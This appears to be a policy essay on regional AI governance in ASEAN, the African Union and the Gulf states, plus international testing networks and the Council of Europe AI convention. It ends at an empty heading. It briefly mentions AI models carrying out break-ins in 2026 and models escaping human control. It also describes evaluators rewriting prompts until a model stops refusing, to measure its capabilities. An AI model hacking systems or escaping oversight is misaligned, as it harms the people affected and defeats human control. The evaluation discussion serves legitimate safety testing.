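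Expectations had been much higher. In its brief, ERIA hoped the agreement would align AI governance in the region with global standards, and some early accounts predicted common safeguards for high-impact AI models. In October 2026 the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, still presented the agreement as a guide for the region on AI, according to CNA's *Landmark ASEAN digital pact will guide region on AI, digital economy* (2026). The prediction about high-impact models looks wrong. JETRO wrote before lawyers had finished the text, so negotiators could have strengthened the AI provisions later, but nothing announced at the signing suggests that they did. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said the first projects would likely be digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents.

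A text on AI cooperation between ASEAN and Japan, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, comes closest to the prediction. It calls for sharing experience of risk-based rules in "high-impact sectors" such as healthcare, education, finance and public administration. These rules concern where people use AI, so they would not cover the training or testing of a frontier model.

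One binding provision could make supervision harder. Radar Digital's *ASEAN signs DEFA agreement for digital trade and payments* (2026) reports that the agreement protects companies' source code, and JETRO expected a rule barring governments from forcing firms to disclose it. A regulator investigating a dangerous model may need to see the code that trained it or the safeguards around it. JETRO also expected a national security exception that governments could invoke without dispute, which would cover the worst cases but perhaps not an ordinary audit of a hospital system.

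The start date is also uncertain. Singapore's trade ministry says the agreement takes effect 180 days after signing, which would be 13 May 2027. But a Philippine official told BusinessWorld that member states must approve it domestically, including through ratification in the Philippines, and JETRO expected it to take effect in late 2027 or 2028. The electronic commerce agreement it replaces was signed in January 2019 and came into force almost three years later. Timor-Leste's representatives took part in the signing, but the country has not yet completed the formal steps for joining.

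Under the DEFA, willing countries can start an initiative and others can join later, so that ASEAN, according to Gan, does not have to move at the pace of its slowest member. The agreement can also grow through later protocols, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada*. This flexibility may matter more for AI safety than the current AI provisions. The ASEAN charter normally requires consensus before a smaller group goes ahead, but in the DEFA members have agreed to this in advance, at least on some subjects. If those subjects include AI, Singapore, Malaysia and Vietnam could agree on a common incident form without waiting for the rest.

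### Whether voluntary rules are worth having

Supporters of ASEAN's approach can argue that voluntary rules allow every member to take part. A binding law that both Singapore and Myanmar would accept would probably require almost nothing, and some members would reject a stricter one. Guidance is also faster to revise. The generative AI edition came eleven months after the original guide, whereas the AI Act took more than three years. JETRO forecast that less developed members would need five to ten years to apply the DEFA, which suggests that a uniform AI law might take about as long to work.

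The value of including every ASEAN member in a voluntary guide depends on how many firms follow it. Suppose seven of the eleven members accept a binding rule and 90% of their firms obey it. If each member has the same number of firms, about 57% of the region's firms follow the rule. A voluntary guide in all eleven countries does better only if more than 57% of firms follow it. If only three members accept the binding rule, that threshold falls to about 25%.

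These figures are invented, and members differ greatly in size. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines together have more than 60% of ASEAN's people. If firms are distributed like people, a binding rule in those three countries would cover as many firms as a binding rule in seven members of average size. A few large members acting together could therefore do more than a guide that every member accepts but few firms read. Their combined market would also be a more serious loss for a developer.

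The objection that voluntary rules bind no developer is strongest for frontier AI. ASEAN can train a bank in Vientiane to use a chatbot sensibly, and that would prevent some harm. But frontier developers have no duty to ASEAN as a bloc, and the guidance gives the bloc no way to find out whether they test their models properly. In China Daily's *ASEAN urged to gear up for a digital pact* (2026), published while the DEFA was still awaiting signature, analysts said the agreement's real test would be whether members could respond to the risks of technologies such as AI. The agreement gives members few means of doing so.

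Phar and Li argued in October 2026 that ASEAN must build its own arrangements whatever Washington and Beijing agree. They are right that the two powers would mainly use a hotline to manage their own crises. If an AI agent disrupted a port in Indonesia, neither government would have to tell Jakarta what it knew. ASEAN could not control the source of the danger, because the developers are elsewhere, but it could build a way to warn its members and help them recover. The Regional CERT already does this for cyberattacks, and the Hanoi declaration calls for timely sharing of information across borders and joint responses. For AI-enabled attacks, the CERT is probably more useful today than the AI Safety Network. There is no similar channel for accidents that are not cyberattacks, such as a medical model giving dangerous advice in Khmer.

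On 16 November 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the ASEAN summit that Australia would work with the group on AI safety standards, removing barriers to digital trade and training workers. The plan included few details about funding or implementation, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026). Albanese called Australia's standards "world-leading", but the government does not plan to bring them to parliament until early 2027. They would require companies to allow independent evaluation of their models and maintain security controls at every stage of development.

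Those two duties would fill the largest gap in ASEAN's guidance, because they concern the models themselves. If the Australian law passes, evaluators could examine a model once for Australia, and ASEAN members could ask for the results before deciding whether to allow the model in their public services. Medicines regulators rely on each other's work in a similar way, and the arrangement would need neither an ASEAN law nor a large ASEAN budget. However, developers might refuse to let the results leave Australia, and some members may be wary of relying on Australia, which signed an American-led declaration on AI supply chains, aimed largely at reducing China's role, at about the time Albanese was in Manila.

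Singapore will have the best chance to use these openings when it takes over as ASEAN's chair in 2027. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, has said that it will try to align members' approaches to AI governance (Goh, 2026, *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair*). Singapore's other plans are mostly about growth, including shared AI tools for small firms and easier data flows (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). Singapore has also sought common rules and testing standards beyond the region. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed them at the United Nations in September 2026 and suggested that a new international institution might be necessary (CNA, 2026, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*).

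## Common strategies in the African Union and the Gulf Cooperation Council

Unlike Singapore, most members of the African Union (AU) have no AI testing toolkit or specialists of their own to draw on when they argue for AI rules at the United Nations. They can still agree on a common strategy, in which a bloc's governments set out shared aims for AI and a timetable for reaching them. The Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) has also been preparing one.

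A common strategy is soft law, which is not enforceable but can align national policies. If Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire define high-risk systems the same way, a company that sells credit scores in both countries can document its system once. Governments can also share costs. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes safety tests in more than 25 African languages. If the tests for one language cost $200,000 to build, a single government would spend $5 million to cover 25 languages, while 25 governments that each built tests for one language and shared them would spend $200,000 apiece.

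Small states can also negotiate as a bloc. Of the AU's 55 members, 54 have a seat in the UN General Assembly, which gives them 28% of its votes. The Assembly decides important questions by a two-thirds majority, so if all 193 members vote, 65 can block a decision. The African states voting together would need 11 more votes to do so.

### The African Union's continental strategy

Ministers from the member states adopted the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy*, which runs from 2025 to 2030, in Accra in July 2024. According to AlgeriaTech, governments were to spend 2025 and 2026 writing national strategies, creating the bodies to run them and raising money. The AU will review progress in 2027, and the main projects start in 2028. CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, counts 15 recommended actions in the strategy and lists health, agriculture and education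 among the priority sectors.

Safety is the eleventh of the 15 actions in the AU's strategy. According to Segun and colleagues, the AU wants technical standards for safe and secure AI across the continent, flexible government rules for advanced systems, an annual conference on AI safety and security, and an expert group on AI and peace. The AU has since appointed the expert group. In August 2025, Segun and colleagues were still proposing an annual AU safety forum, which suggests that the conference had not started. They also say the strategy contains little on technical measures, such as tools that detect disinformation.

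African governments can build on existing data protection laws, which Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, expect to play a key role in regulating AI. But the AU's own data protection treaty, the Malabo Convention, came into force without most of the continent's largest digital markets, so those laws differ from country to country.

### The Kigali declaration

On 4 April 2025, ministers and officials from 52 countries signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at a summit in Kigali. The text published as AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 54 signatories, including the AU itself and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, companies and international partners. CIL (2025), a law centre at the National University of Singapore, gives the same breakdown. Other reports give different numbers of countries.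 Owili's *African countries agree on $60B AI development fund* counts 54 African signatories, while Brookings' *AI is not Africa's savior* counts 49 of the AU's 55 members.

The three AU members missing from the list of signatories are the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic. Congo may be absent because it was fighting rebels who, according to UN experts, had support from Rwanda, the host country. The signatories include Mali, Niger and Sudan, which could not have taken part in an AU decision at the time because the AU had suspended them after coups. More governments could therefore sign a declaration made outside the AU's formal procedures, but it created no legal duties for any of them.

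Most of the declaration's commitments are about building an African AI industry. The signatories promised training, shared datasets, computing centres and a preference for African suppliers in public procurement. On governance, they agreed to bring national policies into line with the AU strategy and supported a platform for sharing policy templates. They also endorsed a scientific panel to study the risks and effects of AI in Africa, which is the closest the declaration comes to a safety measure. Segun and colleagues note that it has little else on safety.

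The signatories also announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, to be raised from governments, companies and philanthropists. That is about 75 times the AU's 2026 budget. Nine months later the fund was still mostly a plan, according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). The declaration has no formula for who pays and no timetable. More than 20 African countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it, and some that had promised money for AI were cutting their health and education budgets. In 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched a separate $10 billion initiative focused on jobs and AI adoption.

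### The Africa AI Council

The Kigali signatories endorsed an advisory Africa AI Council, and Smart Africa's board formally established it in November 2025. allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025) lists the 15 members, whom Smart Africa, the AU Commission and the International Telecommunication Union chose from more than 400 applicants. Seven are ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The other eight include African researchers and entrepreneurs, the Africa director of the Gates Foundation and executives from Google, Microsoft and Orange.

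The Council can only make recommendations. Its six themes are infrastructure, data, market, talent, investment and governance, and none is dedicated to safety. Having Google and Microsoft executives on the Council may help governments obtain cloud services and training, but it is awkward because the Council might one day advise on how to regulate those companies. A cooling-off rule like the European Medicines Agency's would exclude both companies' executives.

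The Africa AI Council first met in person in March 2026, at a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) reports progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships but mentions no decision, document or budget. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* suggests that the Council convene a temporary working group on safety, which would then set up a permanent regional task force. This would not need a treaty or a vote by the African Union's 55 member states.

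In October 2026 a separate group, the Africa Public Interest AI Council, set out to advise governments on public participation, local languages and risks to democracy, according to Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* On 1 December Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched an AI Leaders Collective to turn the continent's AI priorities into results, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026).

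### The Peace and Security Council's communiqué

The AU's Peace and Security Council, a group of 15 member states that deals with conflicts, has also taken up AI. AU members have promised to carry out the Council's decisions, so a firm decision from it would carry more weight than a strategy. On 16 April 2026 its ministers adopted a *Communiqué* (2026) that is mostly a statement of principles. In it they also asked the AU Commission to speed up an African Fund for AI, explore an African Centre of Excellence on AI and finish the Common African Position, an agreed negotiating stance on how AI affects peace, democracy and development. They also wanted a network of national AI centres.

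The ministers were more specific about what they wanted from the outside world, calling for rules that keep weapons under meaningful human control and for industrial policies that support technology transfer and the disclosure of source code. ASEAN's new digital trade agreement instead protects companies' source code. Developers would resist handing their code to dozens of governments, some of which might not keep it secure.

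In *From Optimism to AI Realism* (2026), Solomon Dersso and Previne Habu of Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa, welcome the communiqué as a turn towards realism after the Council's enthusiasm in 2024. But they want more attention to autonomous weapons and drones, which armies already use in several African wars, and to the effect of automation on jobs. They also warn that different parts of the AU are running so many AI initiatives that their policies may conflict, and ask for one framework for the whole organisation.

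| Body or plan | Origin | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Continental AI Strategy | AU ministers, July 2024 | First phase ending, review due in 2027 |
| Advisory group on AI, peace and security | Continental strategy | Appointed and preparing a policy brief |
| Africa AI Council | Kigali declaration, April 2025 | 15 members named, first met in person in March 2026 |
| $60 billion Africa AI Fund | Kigali declaration, April 2025 | On paper in January 2026 |
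| Common African Position on AI | Peace and Security Council | Unfinished in April 2026 |
| Centre of Excellence on AI | Peace and Security Council, April 2026 | Commission asked to explore it |

The AU and Smart Africa have set up two advisory groups. No initiative in the table includes a way to test models, receive incident reports or penalise companies.

### National rules and research capacity

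In practice, the AU strategy depends on what governments do at home. The legal scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u survey these national efforts in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026). Mauritius published the first national strategy in 2018, and more than a dozen African states have since adopted a policy of some kind. Kenya and Ethiopia have draft AI laws, and Morocco, Egypt and Nigeria are considering them. Kenya's bill would create an AI commissioner. Rwanda approved a national AI agency in June 2026 (Whitehead, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*, 2026). South Africa withdrew its draft policy in April 2026 after readers found that AI had invented some of its references.

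Segun and colleagues use the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose researchers looked for evidence of work on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI in 138 countries. They counted government rules, government actions and the work of outside groups such as universities. Of the 41 African countries they examined, 11 (27%) showed any activity, and only Kenya had all three kinds. Africa had the lowest average score of any region. The researchers collected their data between late 2021 and late 2023, so the index leaves out nearly everything that followed ChatGPT. It also counts fairly modest evidence, such as a passage in Kenya's digital plan about making AI systems safe before wide use.

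No African country had an AI safety institute in August 2025, though Kenya belonged to the international network of institutes. Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, which makes it hard to run the large automated tests that institutes elsewhere use on frontier models. But testing takes far less computing power than training, and a researcher can test a model in Hausa while it runs on servers in Virginia. The shortage of computers therefore hinders language testing less than research into how a model works inside, which requires the model itself.

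Africa has a small research community that includes the Global Center on AI Governance, Research ICT Africa, AI Safety South Africa and the ILINA Program in Nairobi. At a roundtable in February 2026, Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town announced an African Compute Initiative to share processors among universities, according to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026). *Pan-African Research Consortium Launches 4-Year AI Governance Project* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that African and European organisations started a four-year project on AI governance in June 2026. These groups could staff the African safety institute that Segun and colleagues propose. The AU has less than a third of the staff it says it needs and could hardly run the institute alone, so a university or a willing government would be a better host.

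### The risks African researchers put first

African researchers tend to start with elections, fraud and dependence on foreign companies, whereas much of the debate in Europe and the United States concerns biological weapons and models that escape human control. Segun and colleagues describe AI-altered audio that spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election, and fraudsters in Ghana who use deepfakes to impersonate relatives and ask for mobile money. They worry that governments with a poor record on dissent will use facial recognition against opponents. They also expect automation to take call-centre work from countries such as Kenya and Ghana, which have built an industry on it. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* likewise gives priority to elections, deepfakes and abuse of women.

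At the February roundtable, Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, went further. He accepted that some scientists should study rogue AI but argued that Africa's existential threats are the immediate ones to democracy, social harmony and people's control over their own lives. This is partly a disagreement about the word "existential", since a system that misleads voters is a very different danger from one that could kill most people. But it also affects how an African safety body would spend a small budget. The catastrophic risks apply to Africa too. Segun and colleagues point out that armed groups in the Sahel already use AI for propaganda, and a pandemic designed with an AI model would reach countries with weak health systems.

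Incident reporting is relevant to both sets of concerns. Chinasa Okolo, a policy specialist at the UN, told the roundtable that existing databases of AI incidents miss most of what happens in Africa, and that searching one for "Africa" returns entries about African Americans. Okolo's examples included automated grading that had harmed students at African universities. Without records, a government cannot show that a product fails more often in its country than elsewhere. An African incident register would cost little and would help against both election deepfakes and AI-enabled cyberattacks. National computer emergency teams could collect the reports, and the AU would only have to agree on a common form.

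### Agreeing early

A bloc that regulates little may still influence what others decide. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, starts from Bradford's account of three centres of digital power, the United States, China and the EU, and objects that it makes everyone else look like a recipient. Spiniello presents the AU strategy as an example of how states can set out their priorities and coordinate their positions before international negotiations reach their final stages. Countries that arrive late can usually only accept or reject a text that others have written. Spiniello also recognises a limit, which is that control of the infrastructure and the agenda stays concentrated even when every country has a seat.

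The best evidence that a bloc can gain by moving negotiations to another forum comes from tax. African governments had long complained that rich countries wrote the rules on taxing multinationals at the OECD. Acting as a group, they proposed negotiating a tax convention at the United Nations, where they had more votes. In November 2023 the General Assembly agreed by 125 votes to 48, with most rich countries against. But the African states could not stop the United States from walking out of the talks in February 2025. The absence of the United States and China would damage an AI agreement even more than a tax treaty, because the frontier developers are based there.

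The AU's main problem has been timing. The Common African Position was still unfinished in April 2026, less than three months before governments met in July for the UN's first dialogue on AI governance. A short list of demands would have been quicker to agree on than a comprehensive study, and might have been enough. For example, African negotiators could have asked for tests in African languages, access to frontier models for African researchers, and a warning when an incident affects their citizens.

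Critics doubt that documents change much. *When Governance Architecture Is Not Governance* (Whitehead, 2026) argues that Africa has real momentum on AI but no real governance beneath it. Yilma and Mutung'u fear that AI laws will go unenforced, as many of Africa's data protection laws have. They also think that Kenya and Ethiopia have copied the EU's risk categories without examining how companies and governments there use AI. The EU's law relies on well-funded regulators and citizens who know their rights, and many African countries lack both.

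The objection is right about enforcement, as the table above shows. It applies less to the AU as a negotiator. A government needs inspectors and courts to enforce a law, but only a few diplomats to vote for an agreed position. The AU is therefore more likely to get something useful from a common position than from a continental AI law. The diplomats would still need expert advice, which is a good reason to pay for research first.

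### The Gulf's ethics manual and planned strategy

The GCC's six members have the money that the AU lacks, but their common AI policy is even lighter. In June 2021, their ministers for digital government approved the General Secretariat's proposal for a team on AI and emerging technologies. The team's main products are a manual on the ethics of using AI, a framework for AI in public services and another for its use in predicting weather and managing disasters. Jasem Albudaiwi, the GCC's Secretary General, listed them in a speech in Abu Dhabi that the GCC (2025) published that October. Officials were also preparing a unified "guiding strategy", a name that suggests another voluntary text. The first remaining challenge Albudaiwi named was the lack of unified legislative standards.

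Bahrain adopted the ethics manual and its own national AI policy on 27 July 2025. According to *Bahrain Launches National AI Policy and Adopts GCC Ethics Manual* (2025), from iGA, the government's digital agency, the manual's principles are that AI should preserve human autonomy, be safe and reliable, treat people fairly and protect their privacy, and that its use should respect Islamic principles and Gulf identity. Bahrain has the smallest economy of the six GCC members, and like Brunei in ASEAN it gained a ready-made text. The national policy is mainly for officials who build and run government services, and the agency mentions no penalties for breaking the manual's principles. Neither document would have much effect on a company that trains a large model in the Gulf for foreign customers.

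The unified strategy will have to build on six national ones. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) compared these using two researchers, who coded the texts separately and agreed well beyond chance (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). The paper describes the six states' approach as soft regulation, meaning that they have strategies and ethical principles but no comprehensive AI law. All six had accepted UNESCO's voluntary recommendation on AI ethics, but none had joined the Council of Europe's binding AI treaty.

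| Principle | National strategies that include it |
|---|---|
| Privacy and data protection | All six |
| Accountability | Five (all but Oman) |
| Transparency | Five (all but Qatar) |
| Fairness | Four (Bahrain, Oman, Saudi Arabia, UAE) |
| Human oversight | Three (Bahrain, Oman, UAE) |
| Robustness and safety | Three (Kuwait, Oman, UAE) |

If officials combine what the members already share, the unified strategy will be strong on privacy and weak on safety. Saudi Arabia, which is building some of the region's largest data centres, is one of the three states whose strategies lack the safety principle. But Albous and colleagues examined only documents up to January 2025 and did not check what officials do with them. A government may also have safety rules outside its AI strategy. Dubai's financial free zone, for instance, has had binding rules since September 2023 on AI systems that process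 personal data.

### Money, energy and data centres

The Gulf states could influence frontier AI in ways that Africa and ASEAN mostly cannot, because they have things developers want, including money. Their sovereign wealth funds, which invest state oil and gas income, hold more than $4 trillion. Abu Dhabi's AI fund, MGX, has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic. Albudaiwi put the members' AI investments at tens of billions of dollars, with plans for hundreds of billions by 2030. These investments are mostly minority stakes, which give the states access and goodwill but not control over how a company tests its models.

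Energy may matter more, because data centres need large amounts of steady electricity. The Gulf has cheap gas, strong sunlight and governments that can approve a power station quickly. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts including cooling, the campus could power about 2.5 million chips. OpenAI is a partner in the first part of the site, a one-gigawatt project called Stargate UAE.

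The six states do not share this advantage equally. Kuwait had to cut power to some districts during the summer of 2024 because demand exceeded supply. The GCC has linked its members' electricity grids, so they could in principle build data centres where power is most plentiful and share the income. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have instead competed to host data centres.

### Who negotiates for chips

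Gulf data centres depend on advanced chips, nearly all of which are American designs. In 2023 the United States began requiring licences to export the most powerful ones to the Gulf, partly because it feared they would reach China. Each government, and often each company, has bargained for its own licences.

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, in a deal that came with security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment. In May 2025, as part of the campus agreement, the UAE promised to align its national security rules more closely with American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. That same week Saudi Arabia launched Humain, a state-owned AI company that immediately announced large chip purchases. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain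 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

No GCC body was a party to any of these deals. The GCC can negotiate as a bloc when its members want it to, as it did for its 2008 free trade agreement with Singapore. On chips, the two largest buyers had little reason to let Kuwait or Oman slow them down, and the United States could get stronger promises by dealing with each buyer separately. The identical limits for G42 and Humain suggest the United States was also careful not to favour one rival over the other.

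The Gulf's most demanding rules for AI infrastructure come from American licences. These mainly govern who may hold and use the chips, and don't restrict what a customer may train on them. That gap matters because a training run on 35,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk in just over eight days. A GCC standard could fill the gap by requiring operators of large data centres to know which customers are training models above that threshold and to ask for their safety test results.

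One state would find it hard to impose such a rule alone. Suppose, using invented figures, that the rule costs a customer $20 million a year, moving to the neighbouring state costs $10 million, and leaving the Gulf costs $50 million because power is more expensive elsewhere. If only the UAE adopts the rule, the customer moves to Saudi Arabia. If both adopt it, the customer stays and complies. A joint standard could therefore be stricter than a national one, but if it cost $60 million, the customer would leave for somewhere like Texas or Malaysia.

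A draft law that Saudi Arabia published in April 2025 would make a common standard harder to apply. It would let foreign governments have data centres on Saudi soil that operate under those governments' laws. Such sites would attract customers who distrust Saudi courts, but GCC rules might not apply to them unless the members wrote an exception into each agreement.

The smaller members of the Gulf Cooperation Council have the most to gain from a common standard. Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman lack the market power to obtain terms like the UAE's, and American officials would repeat work if they had to assess each country separately. If all six members adopted one security standard and the United States accepted it, an Omani company could apply for chips with most of the checks already done. This would require the UAE and Saudi Arabia to share an advantage that each negotiated alone.

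## How standards pass between blocs and to global bodies

A common Gulf security standard would be most useful to an Omani company if the United States accepted it. Most regional AI rules also depend on acceptance elsewhere, because the leading developers and many of the customers are outside the bloc that writes them. A bloc can spread its standards by speaking for its members in a wider body, as the European Community did when it helped found the international council on testing medicines. Regulators can also accept one another's tests while each keeps its own law, and a regional organisation can open its text to countries outside the region.

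### The network of AI institutes

The main international body for testing methods is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They confirmed the new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became the coordinator, according to the British technology ministry's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025).

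The EU is the only bloc in the network, which covers 35 countries when all EU member states are counted. Kenya is the only AU country in it, Singapore is the only ASEAN country, and there are none from the Gulf. Kenya and Singapore belong as individual countries, so nothing they agree to commits their neighbours. China is not a member.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has narrowed both its work and its name. Its *Mission statement* promised alignment on safety research, testing and guidance, but its members now concentrate on the science of measurement, and the network does not decide how safe a model has to be. These changes may have made it easier for the United States to stay, since the Trump administration had already dropped the word "safety" from the name of its own institute.

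NAAIMES released its first best-practice document in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for independent evaluators who run tests that a computer marks, often with the help of another language model. The evaluator first writes down the purpose of the test and the exact ability it should measure. The evaluator then chooses a published set of questions, checking that they are hard enough to separate the leading models and that the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Every model has to be marked the same way, but the prompts may differ, because a prompt that suits one model can hide what another can do. Evaluators should record every change they make to the prompts and compare a sample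 of the automatic marks with human ones.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 75% of a set of chemistry questions but refuses to answer 40% of them, whether it knows the answer or not. One institute uses a plain prompt and reports a score of 45%. Another rewrites the prompt until the refusals stop and reports 75%. If both kept the records the network recommends, a third country can see why the scores differ and that the higher one better indicates what a determined user could get out of the model.

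The document leaves out many of the tests that matter most for catastrophic risk. It does not cover attacks on a model's safeguards, measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave, or studies of whether a model helps people do things they could not do with a web search. It also does not cover how to interpret results. It refers evaluators elsewhere for the special difficulties of testing AI agents, though the members plan to work on agents next. Agents seem the right priority after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026.

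The members that influenced the document had already written guidance of their own. It builds mainly on guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, and also refers to a Singaporean starter kit for testing business applications and the EU Code of Practice's requirements for model evaluations. The EU's AI Office has also contributed to the network's series of posts on good practice, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?* from ISED, a Canadian government department. The AU has no testing guidance of its own, so a seat would at first give it less influence than the EU has, though it could still press for tests in African languages.

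### Accepting one another's tests

Once regulators agree on a testing method, they can move to mutual recognition, so that a developer that had passed a test in Singapore would not have to repeat it in Brussels. Each regulator would need to trust that the other was competent and was testing for the same dangers, and would want to see the evidence. Sharing that evidence is especially difficult for AI. Canada's institute wants evaluators to be open about their aims and methods but to withhold sensitive material, such as questions about biological weapons, because publishing it would help criminals and let developers train on the answers. Regulators would have to exchange that material confidentially or accept each other's verdicts without seeing the questions.

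Governments have made more progress with mapping, which means comparing two sets of rules so that a company following one can see what else the other requires. In 2023 Singapore and NIST published a mapping between AI Verify and the American framework for managing AI risk. In November 2024 the EU's AI Office and Singapore's safety institute agreed to share information and cooperate on testing. A guide comparing ASEAN's data-transfer clauses with the EU's does a similar job for privacy. A mapping saves a company some legal work, but the company must still satisfy both sets of rules.

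The EU AI Act allows testing bodies in another country to certify high-risk systems for the EU market if that country has an agreement with the EU. But the high-risk rules start to apply only in December 2027, and developers may assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, so there will be few certificates to exchange. The Act has no certificate for general-purpose models.

Recognition also becomes unwieldy as more countries take part. Every pair of regimes needs its own agreement, so *n* regimes need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements, whereas each regime accedes once to a common standard.

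| Separate regimes | Pairwise agreements | Accessions to a common standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 |
| 99 (every member of the four blocs) | 4,851 | 99 |

Two countries need only one agreement, which may be one reason pairs of countries have moved fastest on AI. With more than three countries, a common standard needs fewer signatures than separate agreements between every pair, and it is easier to revise. Under pairwise agreements, if one of 20 regimes rewrites its tests, it may have to reopen 19 agreements. But all 20 governments have to agree on the text of a common standard before any of them can join it, whereas a pair can start at once.

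Blocs could greatly reduce the number of agreements needed. If each of the four blocs had a common standard, their 99 members would each accede to their own bloc's standard, and the blocs would need six agreements among themselves. That makes 105 in total, compared with 4,851 if every pair of countries negotiated separately. But of the four, only the EU has an AI law that binds all its members. If the EU counts as one regime and the other 72 countries negotiate separately, they would need 2,628 agreements.

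Testing can become less thorough when one regulator accepts another's results. Suppose each of two regulators has an 80% chance of finding a particular flaw. If both test the model independently, there is a 96% chance that at least one finds it. If the second accepts the first's result instead, the chance falls to 80%. The actual drop would be smaller, because regulators that use the same questions tend to miss the same flaws. A developer that can choose its regulator will also be tempted to pick the more lenient one. An agreement could cover routine tests and leave each country free to run tests that find different flaws, such as tests in its own languages.

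### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its 46 member states include all 27 EU countries. It began work on an AI treaty in 2019, and eleven outside states joined the negotiations, including the United States, Japan, Mexico and Australia. The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

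The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) requires governments to protect human rights and democratic processes when anyone develops or uses AI, and to give people whose rights are violated a way to complain. Governments must also identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and, "where appropriate", require tests before first use. These duties apply in full to public authorities, but each government can choose whether to apply them to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" instead.

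The convention excludes defence, and governments need not apply it to national security. It also mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use so, like the AI Act, it may not cover a frontier model that a developer uses only internally. Within two years of joining, parties must report on what they have done, but the convention has no fines or inspectors.

Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatures and one ratification as of late October 2026. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, and its 27 states do not plan to ratify separately, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from the other 19 members. Fifteen of those have signed. If four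 of them ratified in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027. The United States signed under President Biden, and its ratification now seems unlikely.

The EU has joined without its member states because the convention overlaps so much with the AI Act that only the EU has the power to conclude it, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, the body that will interpret the convention and consider amendments. If every signatory ratified and the others had one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of 47 votes (57%), compared with 1 of 21 if it had a single vote. The parties will adopt the voting rules by consensus, so any of them could block the EU's request, in which case the Commission is supposed to propose that the member states join alongside the EU. Small countries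 might hesitate to ratify if the EU could outvote all the other parties combined.

Countries that took no part in the negotiations can join only after the convention is in force, and only if every party agrees to invite them. The accession clause covers only states, so ASEAN and the AU could not join as organisations, as the EU has. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that five of the eleven outside negotiators were Latin American and none came from Africa or from South or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the drafting committee in 2025, after the text was final.

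Regional treaties can take decades to attract members from other regions. The Council of Europe's older data protection convention opened for signature in 1981 and took effect in 1985, but Uruguay, the first party from outside Europe, joined only in 2013. Seven more non-European countries followed, five of them African. A delay that long would do more harm in AI than it did in data protection.

The convention would have little immediate effect on frontier safety, even if dozens of countries joined. The EU will implement it only through existing laws, chiefly the AI Act, so European developers get no new duties. Elsewhere it would spread general human rights principles, which matter for facial recognition or automated welfare decisions but not much for testing whether a model can escape its developer's control. The parties can add instruments on specific subjects, and one on sharing incident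 reports would be more useful for safety than the convention itself.

### Different tools for the same ends

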